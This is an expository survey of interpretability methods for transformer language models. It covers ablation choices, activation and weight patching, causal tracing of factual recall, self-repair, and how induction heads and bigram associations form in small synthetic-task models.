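A component can have a large contribution in an attribution graph even if the model would predict almost as well without it. To test whether a prediction depends on a component, researchers change the component's output while the model runs and measure how the prediction changes. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

### What to put in a component's place

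Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other text. Suppose a head at "bank" adds $(5, 1)$ after "steep" and $(5, -1)$ after "closed", and both are equally common. Zero ablation removes the whole vector. Mean ablation leaves $(5, 0)$, so it removes only the part that differs between the two contexts. Resampling may turn $(5, 1)$ into $(5, -1)$, which gives later layers the wrong sense of the word.

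If zero ablation makes the prediction worse, the only cause may be the missing 5, which carries no information about the context. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score answers, calls zero ablation off-distribution by construction, because it creates internal states that the model doesn't meet in normal use. Mean ablation disturbs the model less, but its effect depends on which texts are used for the average. Replacing the head's output with its average over all tokens removes both token-level and contextual information. If the average covers only occurrences of "bank", the replacement keeps whatever the head usually adds there and removes only the variation between contexts, which makes it an experimental version of the statistical definition of "token-level".

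### Necessary and sufficient

Activation patching uses two runs of a model, a clean one that gives the right answer and a corrupted one that doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching between them. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and shows which activations are necessary for the answer. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer.

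Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one at a time changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer. If an MLP needs input from both heads, noising either one breaks the prediction, and denoising only one does not restore it.

Attention knockout is more specific because it sets the attention weights between chosen positions to zero, which tests whether information travels along that route. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, used it on a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to write code for a list of small tasks. They had found 122 heads whose outputs encode the next task. They then stopped all other heads in layer 20 and above, about 93% of the heads there, from reading that task's description and the rest of the prompt after it. The model still mostly wrote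 the right code. But blocking the 122 heads instead also did little harm, and performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. With the lower layers intact, the 122 heads are therefore nearly sufficient but not necessary, and the second test alone might have made them look unimportant.

### Following one fact through a model

The best-known use of these methods is to find out how a model recalls facts. For example, a model should continue the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". On the usual account, early attention at "Wagner" brings in "Honus", and early MLPs then add facts about the person to the vector at "Wagner", including his sport. Attention also brings the question, "plays the sport of", to the last position. In later layers, heads at the last position attend to "Wagner" and copy "baseball" from it.

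The MLPs that recall the fact are position-wise, but the fact is contextual, because "Wagner" alone could equally mean the composer. With a one-token subject like "Italy", the same kind of MLP could add "Rome" from the token alone, and the fact would be token-level at "Italy". In both cases the fact is contextual at the last position, because attention has to bring it there.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored internal states from a run without noise. They called this form of denoising causal tracing. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token was particularly effective at recovering the answer, and most of that effect went through the MLPs. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of a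 single MLP in those layers.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to find when information reaches the last position. Information about the relation arrived in earlier layers than information about the subject. When they disabled early MLPs at the subject, fewer of the subject's attributes appeared in its vector.

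The localisation claims may depend on the use of noise to corrupt the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice of corruption and metric can change the results, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions make a model behave abnormally. It recommends replacing tokens with similar ones, such as one person's name with another's, instead of adding noise.

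Another objection is that causal tracing finds where information passes, which need not be where the weights store it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits can succeed in many layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

This account is still standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the MLPs as the main place where models recall facts. It describes an idealised mechanism in which a single large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" feature. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses a similar picture, with the token "Jordan" as its example. It acknowledges that this is a simplification because real models spread features over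 many neurons.

The components that matter most for factual recall may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled attention and MLP outputs and found that recall depended mostly on early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama models, but on early attention in Qwen models. The type of attention doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama and Qwen models both share keys and values between heads. Vocabulary size is also an unlikely explanation, because Llama-3.2-1B's vocabulary is nearly as large as Qwen's.

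This result doesn't establish that Qwen stores facts in its attention weights. If early attention fails to carry information from "Honus" to "Wagner", the MLPs can't recall the right person, so disabling attention would destroy recall even if the MLPs stored every fact. Llama's MLPs also depend on early attention in this way, though, so there is probably some real difference between the families.

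### When the subject stops mattering

If later heads copy the answer to the last position, changing the vectors at the subject after that point should have no effect. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in three 32-layer models with questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" At one layer, they replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" when the layer was low in the model, but the answer stayed "Rome" when it was in roughly the top third.

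They also replaced the vectors at all earlier positions with random ones of the same length. On the capitals, the models withstood this in about the top 30% of layers. In a milder test, they froze the vectors at earlier positions at one layer and let all higher layers read them. This did no harm when the frozen layer was about halfway up or higher. Because the higher layers could still read from earlier tokens, the test shows only that those tokens need little further processing after that point.

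Other tasks are more sensitive to these changes. On sums such as "1+2+3=", a model trained for mathematics tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of its layers. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from a given layer upwards, accuracy on these sums fell to chance whichever layer they started from. On reading comprehension, Mistral-7B matched its normal score only if the freezing began at layer 30. Naming a capital requires moving only one short fact, so it probably makes the upper layers look more independent of the text than they usually are.

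### Deleting and exchanging layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, but removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, as did moving the last layer in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so some of the layers' operations apparently work in either order.

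Together with other measurements, this led them to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve, while logit-lens predictions hardly do |
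| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into next-token predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The promoting neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on these neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of neurons did better than those that used any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself, which fits the idea that many neurons each contribute to a prediction.

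The stages overlap, and they describe averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues note that a particular kind of token, such as the end of a name in a factual prompt, may go through a different sequence.

The evidence for detokenization is also ambiguous. In Pythia, the first layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token as input, and its output acts as an extended embedding of that token. Deleting the layer removes both this embedding and whatever attention brings in from neighbouring tokens. The damage could therefore come mainly from losing information about individual tokens rather than from failing to join them.

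### Whether later layers compute anything new

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked what the second half of a model adds, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$ and adds $\bar{\Delta}_l$ after the skip, the relative change is

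$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the current prediction about as much. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect on later positions, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. The upper layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction more or less independently of each other, producing few intermediate results that later tokens use.

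Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems rely on deeper layers, as they should if a model solves problems in steps. They tested questions that chain several facts together and mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. They then trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

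The layer-skipping result is the strongest of these, but it comes from only ten mathematics problems. The linear maps are weaker evidence because two models that process text in a similar order would show the same pattern even if the larger one also computed things the smaller one couldn't. Those extra computations would be in the part the map fails to predict. Models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, so the pattern isn't a fixed property of transformers.

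They also found that layers in most of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tended to write against the existing stream, while layers in the second half tended to write along it. Gerstner and Schütze had earlier found the opposite pattern in the weights of individual neurons. Neurons in early-middle layers mostly strengthen what they detect, and those in the last layers mostly erase it. The two results can both be right, because a layer's output can point along the whole stream while many of its neurons remove particular directions.

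Experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* suggest that middle layers contribute most to reasoning. They scored attention heads by whether pairs of them carried information jointly or redundantly over time. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the heads with the most joint information, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the most redundant heads. In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the most joint information were concentrated in the middle layers.

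They also trained probes on patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and tested them on "oil pig pig oil". The shared pattern was easiest to detect in what the middle layers add to the stream. Token identity was harder to recover from these additions, but it could still be present in the stream itself. The probes received only each layer's addition as input, and that addition doesn't have to repeat information the stream already contains.

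### Upper layers still read recent tokens

The results so far might suggest that attention could stop well before the last layer. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training versions of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B in which the prompt goes through only the first 24 layers, while generated tokens go through all 32. In the top eight layers, a generated token can attend only to generated tokens and the prompt's opening marker. In a further variant, each generated token in those layers can attend only to itself and the opening marker.

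| Top eight layers can read | Average | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.4 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 74.6 | 46.6 | 36.1 |
| Generated tokens and the marker | 51.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| The present position and the marker | 47.2 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 71.0 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

Hiding the prompt barely lowered the average score, but also hiding the other generated tokens lowered it by four points. Applying the same restrictions to only the top four layers lowered the average from 51.3 to 50.0. The upper layers therefore need contextual information, at least from the text the model has just produced. This is consistent with the layer-skipping result, because Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's additions at earlier positions, and later tokens could still attend to everything else there.

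Hiding the prompt does little harm only if the model is trained with it hidden. When Oh and colleagues imposed the same 24-layer limit on an ordinary model without retraining it, exact answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions about documents, fell from 55.4% to 37.5%. With training, they stayed at 55.4%. Some of the loss may come from hiding the opening marker as well, since many heads use it as a default target for attention. Still, we can't reliably infer what an ordinary model uses from what a model can learn to do without. The study covers one architecture, and small differences between its averages could be noise, but the four-point drop appeared in all five categories.

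### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model, using factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. The direct effect is how much a layer's output adds to the answer's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much the logit changes when that output is replaced with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

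The cause was compensation by later layers. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lowered that logit, lowered it less. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for them to develop.

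Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If resampling removes that 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied a great deal between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the prediction improved when they removed a helpful head.

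Part of this repair requires no other component to react. If the final normalisation divides by $S$ in the normal run and by $S'$ after the ablation, then with everything else fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, removing the head's contribution of 0.5 changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for around 30% of self-repair, though they treat this as a rough indication.

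Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often do much of this erasing, but which neurons do it varies from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

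Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scale, using path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes, or avoiding zero ablation. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so a search for the most important components will often still find them. Self-repair is a bigger problem for claims that a component does nothing. If removing a head that carries "baseball" from "Wagner" to the last position barely changes the answer, another head may have taken over, so this doesn't show that the last position didn't need information from the name.

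### Credit for output that disappears

Direct logit attribution has the opposite weakness, because it can credit a component whose output is erased before the end of the model. In the four-layer model where they found such erasure, Janiak and colleagues compared the credit for the erasing heads with the credit for the first-layer head whose output those heads remove. Over 30 text samples, the two were strongly anticorrelated ($r = -0.70$), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's credit on average.

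The cupboard prompt was one of four, each written for a next token that the first head's output happened to favour. On all four, the head kept its credit when its input came from unrelated text, while other high-credit heads lost theirs. The researchers picked these tokens to expose the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which tends to cancel such constant credit, and checking attributions with activation patching. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used direct logit attribution in a model of Sudoku and found that certain heads lower the score of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. It then tested this with mean ablation. For a head that covers three columns, the measured effect was 1.43 logits on its own columns and −0.17 on a control. Such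 close agreement between the two methods makes erasure an unlikely explanation.

### Whether a component originates a signal or carries it

Even a correct patching result does not show where a signal originates. Suppose training changes an early neuron so that it outputs 1 instead of 0 when the user asks for capital letters, and a later head, whose weights training did not change, copies that output. Patching the head's activation from the trained model into the untrained one reproduces the full signal, even though the change that produced it is in the neuron.

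*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore swaps weights instead of activations. It gives a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same input, and copies one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. In the example, patching the head's weights has no effect, while patching the neuron's weights restores the signal.

To measure the signal, they average the difference between the tuned model's vectors with and without an instruction, which gives a direction for that instruction. If $F$ is the cosine similarity between a model's vector and this direction, the score of component $c$ is the average over inputs of

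$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

A score of 1 means that this component's weights alone close the whole gap.

When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to write in capital letters, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified more neurons in shallow layers. Removing the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons originate the signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. The heads also attended more to the instruction than they did in the base model.

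They then traced backwards from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. Weight patching had also found an average of 35% of these neurons over six instructions, and 54% for the best-matching head. This overlap supports the proposed order, but some of it arises because both rankings favour neurons whose weights changed a lot.

The comparison between heads and neurons is slightly uneven because the method swaps only a head's query and output weights, since several heads can share keys and values. It would therefore miss a head whose important changes are in its keys or values. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based approximation takes six seconds and finds 80% of the same top neurons, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model.

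Weight patching also locates only the differences between two models. If the base model and the tuned model both store the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball, swapping the weights that hold it may change nothing. Using weight patching to find where a model stores a fact would require a closely matched model that lacks the fact.

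## Small models trained on tasks with a known division

In experiments on pretrained models, nobody knows in advance which predictions need the context. If researchers generate the training text from their own rules, they know for every position whether the current token is enough to predict the next one, so they can check whether a component does the job they assign to it. The models are also small enough for researchers to inspect matrix by matrix.

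### Fixed successors and successors that change

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses generated sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow fixed bigram statistics estimated from Shakespeare. But each sequence has a few trigger characters, and each trigger has a single successor, drawn anew for every sequence. If "t" is a trigger, "s" might follow every "t" in one sequence and "k" in the next. The fixed statistics make "h" likely after "t", so a model can predict "s" only by looking back at what followed an earlier "t".

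A two-layer transformer predicted a trigger's successor correctly more than 99% of the time from the trigger's second occurrence on, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. The second layer had developed an induction head. When the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, this head responded only to them, so its attention weights had stored token-level information about which characters are triggers. When the triggers also varied between sequences, the head responded to every repeated character, and accuracy was 95%. The head's prediction could then conflict with the fixed bigram probabilities. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) analyses this conflict for two competing successors and finds that the output depends both on those probabilities and on how often each pair occurs in the context.

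### Weights as stored pairs

To see how training builds these abilities, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and trained the remaining four. In their proposed solution, each of the four stores a list of pairs:

| Trained matrix | Pairs it should store |
|---|---|
| First-layer keys | Each position with the one before it |
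| Second-layer keys | Each trigger with the copy of it that the first layer moved one place on |
| Second-layer output | Each attended token with the output direction for the same token |
| Feed-forward | Each token with its usual successors |

A matrix can store pairs as a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

If the input vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, then $W u_i$ is close to $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Suppose $W$ stores "q" → "u" with strength 3 and "t" → "h" with strength 2. Multiplying $W$ by the vector for "q" gives 3 times the vector for "u", plus a small multiple of the vector for "h". Two random vectors in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so that multiple is roughly 2 × 0.09, or about 0.2.

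Gradient descent produces matrices of this form. For a matrix that maps a token $z$ to scores for the next token $k$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\hat{p}(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z))\; w_U(k)\, w_E(z)^\top\big]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability, $p$ the true one, and $w_E$ and $w_U$ the embedding and unembedding vectors. Each step therefore strengthens the pairs that the model underrates and weakens those it overrates. The feed-forward matrix can solve its part of the task by storing $\log p(k \mid z)$ for every pair, which makes it a bigram table.

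Given the sum of the vectors for "sap" and "iens", such a memory returns what it stores for "sap" plus what it stores for "iens". It can't return a new vector for "sapiens". That requires a nonlinear layer, which fits the evidence that models join word pieces mainly in their MLPs.

### Which ability comes first

Bietti and colleagues tested the proposed solution during training by counting how often each attention matrix matched an input to the correct output and comparing the feed-forward matrix's predictions with the true bigram statistics. The model learned the fixed bigrams quickly and the induction mechanism more slowly.

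The parts of the induction mechanism were also learned in order. When the researchers froze the second layer's output matrix for the first 300 steps, the key matrices learned nothing. The output matrix, however, could learn its pairs while attention was still spread evenly over the text. The head then receives an average of the whole sequence, which always includes the correct successor but may not include other characters. This average is a poor basis for predictions, but it is enough for the matrix to learn to copy. Attending to the right place helps only after the matrix has learned this.

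The feed-forward matrix learned the bigrams partly because of the model's design, in which it is the only trained matrix that maps the current token directly to an output. But it became less like a pure bigram table late in training, perhaps because its input also contains the induction head's output.

### A frequent answer and a correct one

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a model whose attention was better able to learn the fixed part. It has trainable value matrices and a full MLP in both layers. The task has one trigger token, whose correct successor changes from sequence to sequence. Half the time, a noise token that is the same in every sequence replaces the correct successor. After "John gave a book to", for example, the noise token is like "the", which is likely whatever came before, while the correct successor is like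 "Mary", which the model can predict only from an earlier mention.

The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, which was the correct rate. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP, the model gave the correct successor a probability of about 0.98. The second layer's attention had also learned to ignore positions where the noise token followed the trigger.

Their explanation concerns the first gradient steps, in a simpler model with one attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer. Every training sequence ends in the trigger, so the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger's vector. Half of these examples strengthen the link from the trigger to the noise token. The other half are divided among 65 possible successors, so each gets a share of less than 1%. If noise has probability $\alpha$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step puts the noise token ahead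 of all others by about

$$\eta\,\alpha \;\text{ through the feed-forward layer,} \qquad \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{N} \;\text{ through attention}$$

with $N$ the number of ordinary tokens. The attention term is smaller because the value matrix receives an average over the whole text, in which no token stands out. A higher learning rate could make up for this, but attention would also need many more examples before the signal rose above the sampling noise. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise token, the attention weights get their clearest signal from the correct successors.

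The proof covers only the start of training in a linear model. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) supports the same order in a different task, where gradient descent learned the output layer before the attention weights. It also proves that training the attention weights for one step and then training only the output layer can't solve that task.

### Attention can store associations too

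The architecture does not force this division. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward layers, the value matrix learned both the noise token and the correct successors. The noise lay in a direction with a small singular value, so they could remove it by keeping only the directions with larger singular values.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar mixture in a two-layer attention-only model. One part of the weights maps a token to its usual partner, and three other parts together use the context. The fixed association also slows the contextual mechanism's learning by shrinking its gradient, presumably because already correct predictions leave little error to learn from.

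The same holds for facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a model with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question in a synthetic fact task if either part has enough parameters for the number of facts. The model can store the facts in the value matrices, the MLP or both. Researchers who want the MLP to store them may have to restrict attention. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) did this through several changes, including removing the residual connections and fixing the attention layer's value and output matrices so they pass vectors on unchanged.

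### What a token's own vector learns about context

Training can also put information about typical contexts into vectors that depend on a single token. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial grammar. Its tokens fall into categories A, B, M and N, plus random filler. Tokens from A and B form two patterns, BAA and ABA. Somewhere in the same seven-token string, an M token accompanies BAA and an N token accompanies ABA. Additional strings make M and N occur together as often as chance predicts.

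The models were small BERT-style transformers trained to fill in masked tokens. They compute the first layer's value vectors before any attention takes place. After 4,000 training steps, these vectors had separated for A and B tokens, while those for M and N still formed one cluster. By step 39,200, M and N had separated too. In a control grammar where both M and N accompany ABA, they never separated, even with 15 times as much training.

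Ordinary statistics about neighbouring tokens could separate M from N, even if the model doesn't treat BAA and ABA as units. An M can stand directly before the B of BAA, and does so in a fifth of the strings with BAA if all placements are equally likely. An N never stands directly before a B, because ABA starts with A. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model treats the two patterns as units and learns which tokens accompany them, since both contain two A tokens and one B. The control grammar doesn't rule out an explanation based on neighbouring tokens, because it also removes the difference in whether M and N can directly precede a B.

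Their prediction test is more convincing. They masked the tokens on both sides of a "BA" pair, so that only an M or N elsewhere in the string showed which side should have the other A. They left out strings where an M came directly before BAA. The probability of an A in the right place, averaged over 100 models, approached 1. The models had clearly learned the link between the patterns and their companions, although the value vectors may have separated for a simpler reason.

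### When induction heads appear

In models trained on ordinary text, a contextual mechanism also takes time to form. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. An advantage of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form the standard induction head, showed neither change.

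To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the previous token's key into the present one:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $s$, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can match the token before each position without an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence.

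The timing depends on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads start to form after about

$$573{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

training tokens, where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million. The size of the model, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. How often pairs of tokens recur within a text affected the strength of the heads, and with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer none formed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) sped up their formation in four small Pythia models by adding synthetic text with suitable structure.

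Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed much of the training signal for copying from a 1-billion-parameter model. They left out of the training loss the 31.7% of positions where an induction head could have predicted the correct token. They tested the model on prompts such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where it has to infer the task and produce an answer that isn't in the prompt.

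| Test | Ordinary training | Without copying incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (after 5,000 steps) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks with new answers, usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Ignoring the same number of random positions left copying at 93.5%, so the choice of positions mattered. The main comparison uses one training run per condition, and the altered model still developed some weak induction heads. But the altered model learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, without the sudden jump. The jump seems to mark when a model learns to copy, which is only one of the ways it uses context.

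Induction heads can also do more than copy exact matches. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences that each had their own random rules, so a model could get the right probabilities only from the context. They showed that an induction circuit can weight every earlier position by how many recent tokens match there, with more matches giving a larger weight. In a simple case, a position $s$ with $n_s$ matching tokens gets the weight $e^{\beta n_s}$.

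Suppose $\beta = 2$. One earlier position matches the last two tokens and continues with "slippery", and ten positions match only one token and continue with "closed". The weights are $e^4 \approx 55$ for "slippery" and $10\,e^2 \approx 74$ for "closed", so the head favours "closed". With $\beta = 4$, the weights are $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $10\,e^4 \approx 546$, so it favours "slippery". A marker at the start of the text can add a constant amount to every token's count, which keeps the model from ruling out continuations it hasn't seen. In some settings, the trained models did better than standard counting methods.

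### How far n-gram rules describe predictions

D'Angelo and colleagues' models count patterns within one text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how well patterns counted in the training data describe a model's predictions. Nguyen used a set of rules, each of which takes the last few tokens, keeps some, and drops others or replaces them with wildcards. The rule then predicts the token that most often followed the resulting pattern in the training data. For each prediction of a 160-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, Nguyen picked the rule closest to it and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice.

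| Maximum number of preceding tokens | Closest rule agrees | One fixed rule agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The fixed rule uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data. The first row, the most relevant to token-level computation, shows that the present token alone accounts for the model's top choice less than a third of the time, even in simple stories. With seven tokens there are 378 rules, and the rule is chosen after the model's prediction is known, so the 78% figure (68% on Wikipedia) shows only that some rule usually fits. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations.

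During training, the model first moved closer to all the rules. It later moved away from those that use four tokens or fewer but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models with n-gram statistics throughout training and finds similar phases in different architectures. The progression from short to long contexts may therefore depend more on language and the training objective than on the split between attention and MLPs.

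A model whose predictions agree with a rule does not necessarily store a table of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learned n-gram languages with arbitrary probabilities less well than counting methods did.

### Looking for the division in pretrained models

Pythia-1B shows a similar learning order. Chen and colleagues tested it at different points in training with sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the". It preferred the correct name to both "the" and the wrong name only after 2,000 steps.

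To test where the frequent associations are stored, they used LASER, a 2023 method, to replace MLP weight matrices with approximations of much lower rank. This should weaken the associations if MLPs store them. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. On the sentences about names, the right name went from 2.3 times as probable as "the" to 12.3 times.

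This result supports the division less strongly than it appears to. "The" is a good continuation after "in", so the change doesn't correct an error. "Spain" counts as contextual here because "in" alone doesn't suggest it, but the earlier experiments on factual recall indicate that MLPs at the "Madrid" token may help supply it. Since LASER tends to work best on fairly deep MLPs, the result may reflect a difference between late and earlier MLPs more than one between MLPs and attention.

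The benefit was also limited on grade-school maths problems. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for different numbers of worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | +10.1 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

If the MLPs mainly supplied distracting associations, reducing their rank should still help, or at least do no harm, when the prompt contains more examples to reason from.

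In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights, except the embeddings and normalisation, are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram predictions. The first MLP contained more of these weights than any other component, which is consistent with its role as an extended embedding.

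But 17.9% of them were in attention layers by the end of training. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so the remaining 82.1% is only modestly more than their share. The search also favoured the first MLP in an untrained model, so part of the pattern may come from the architecture or the search method.

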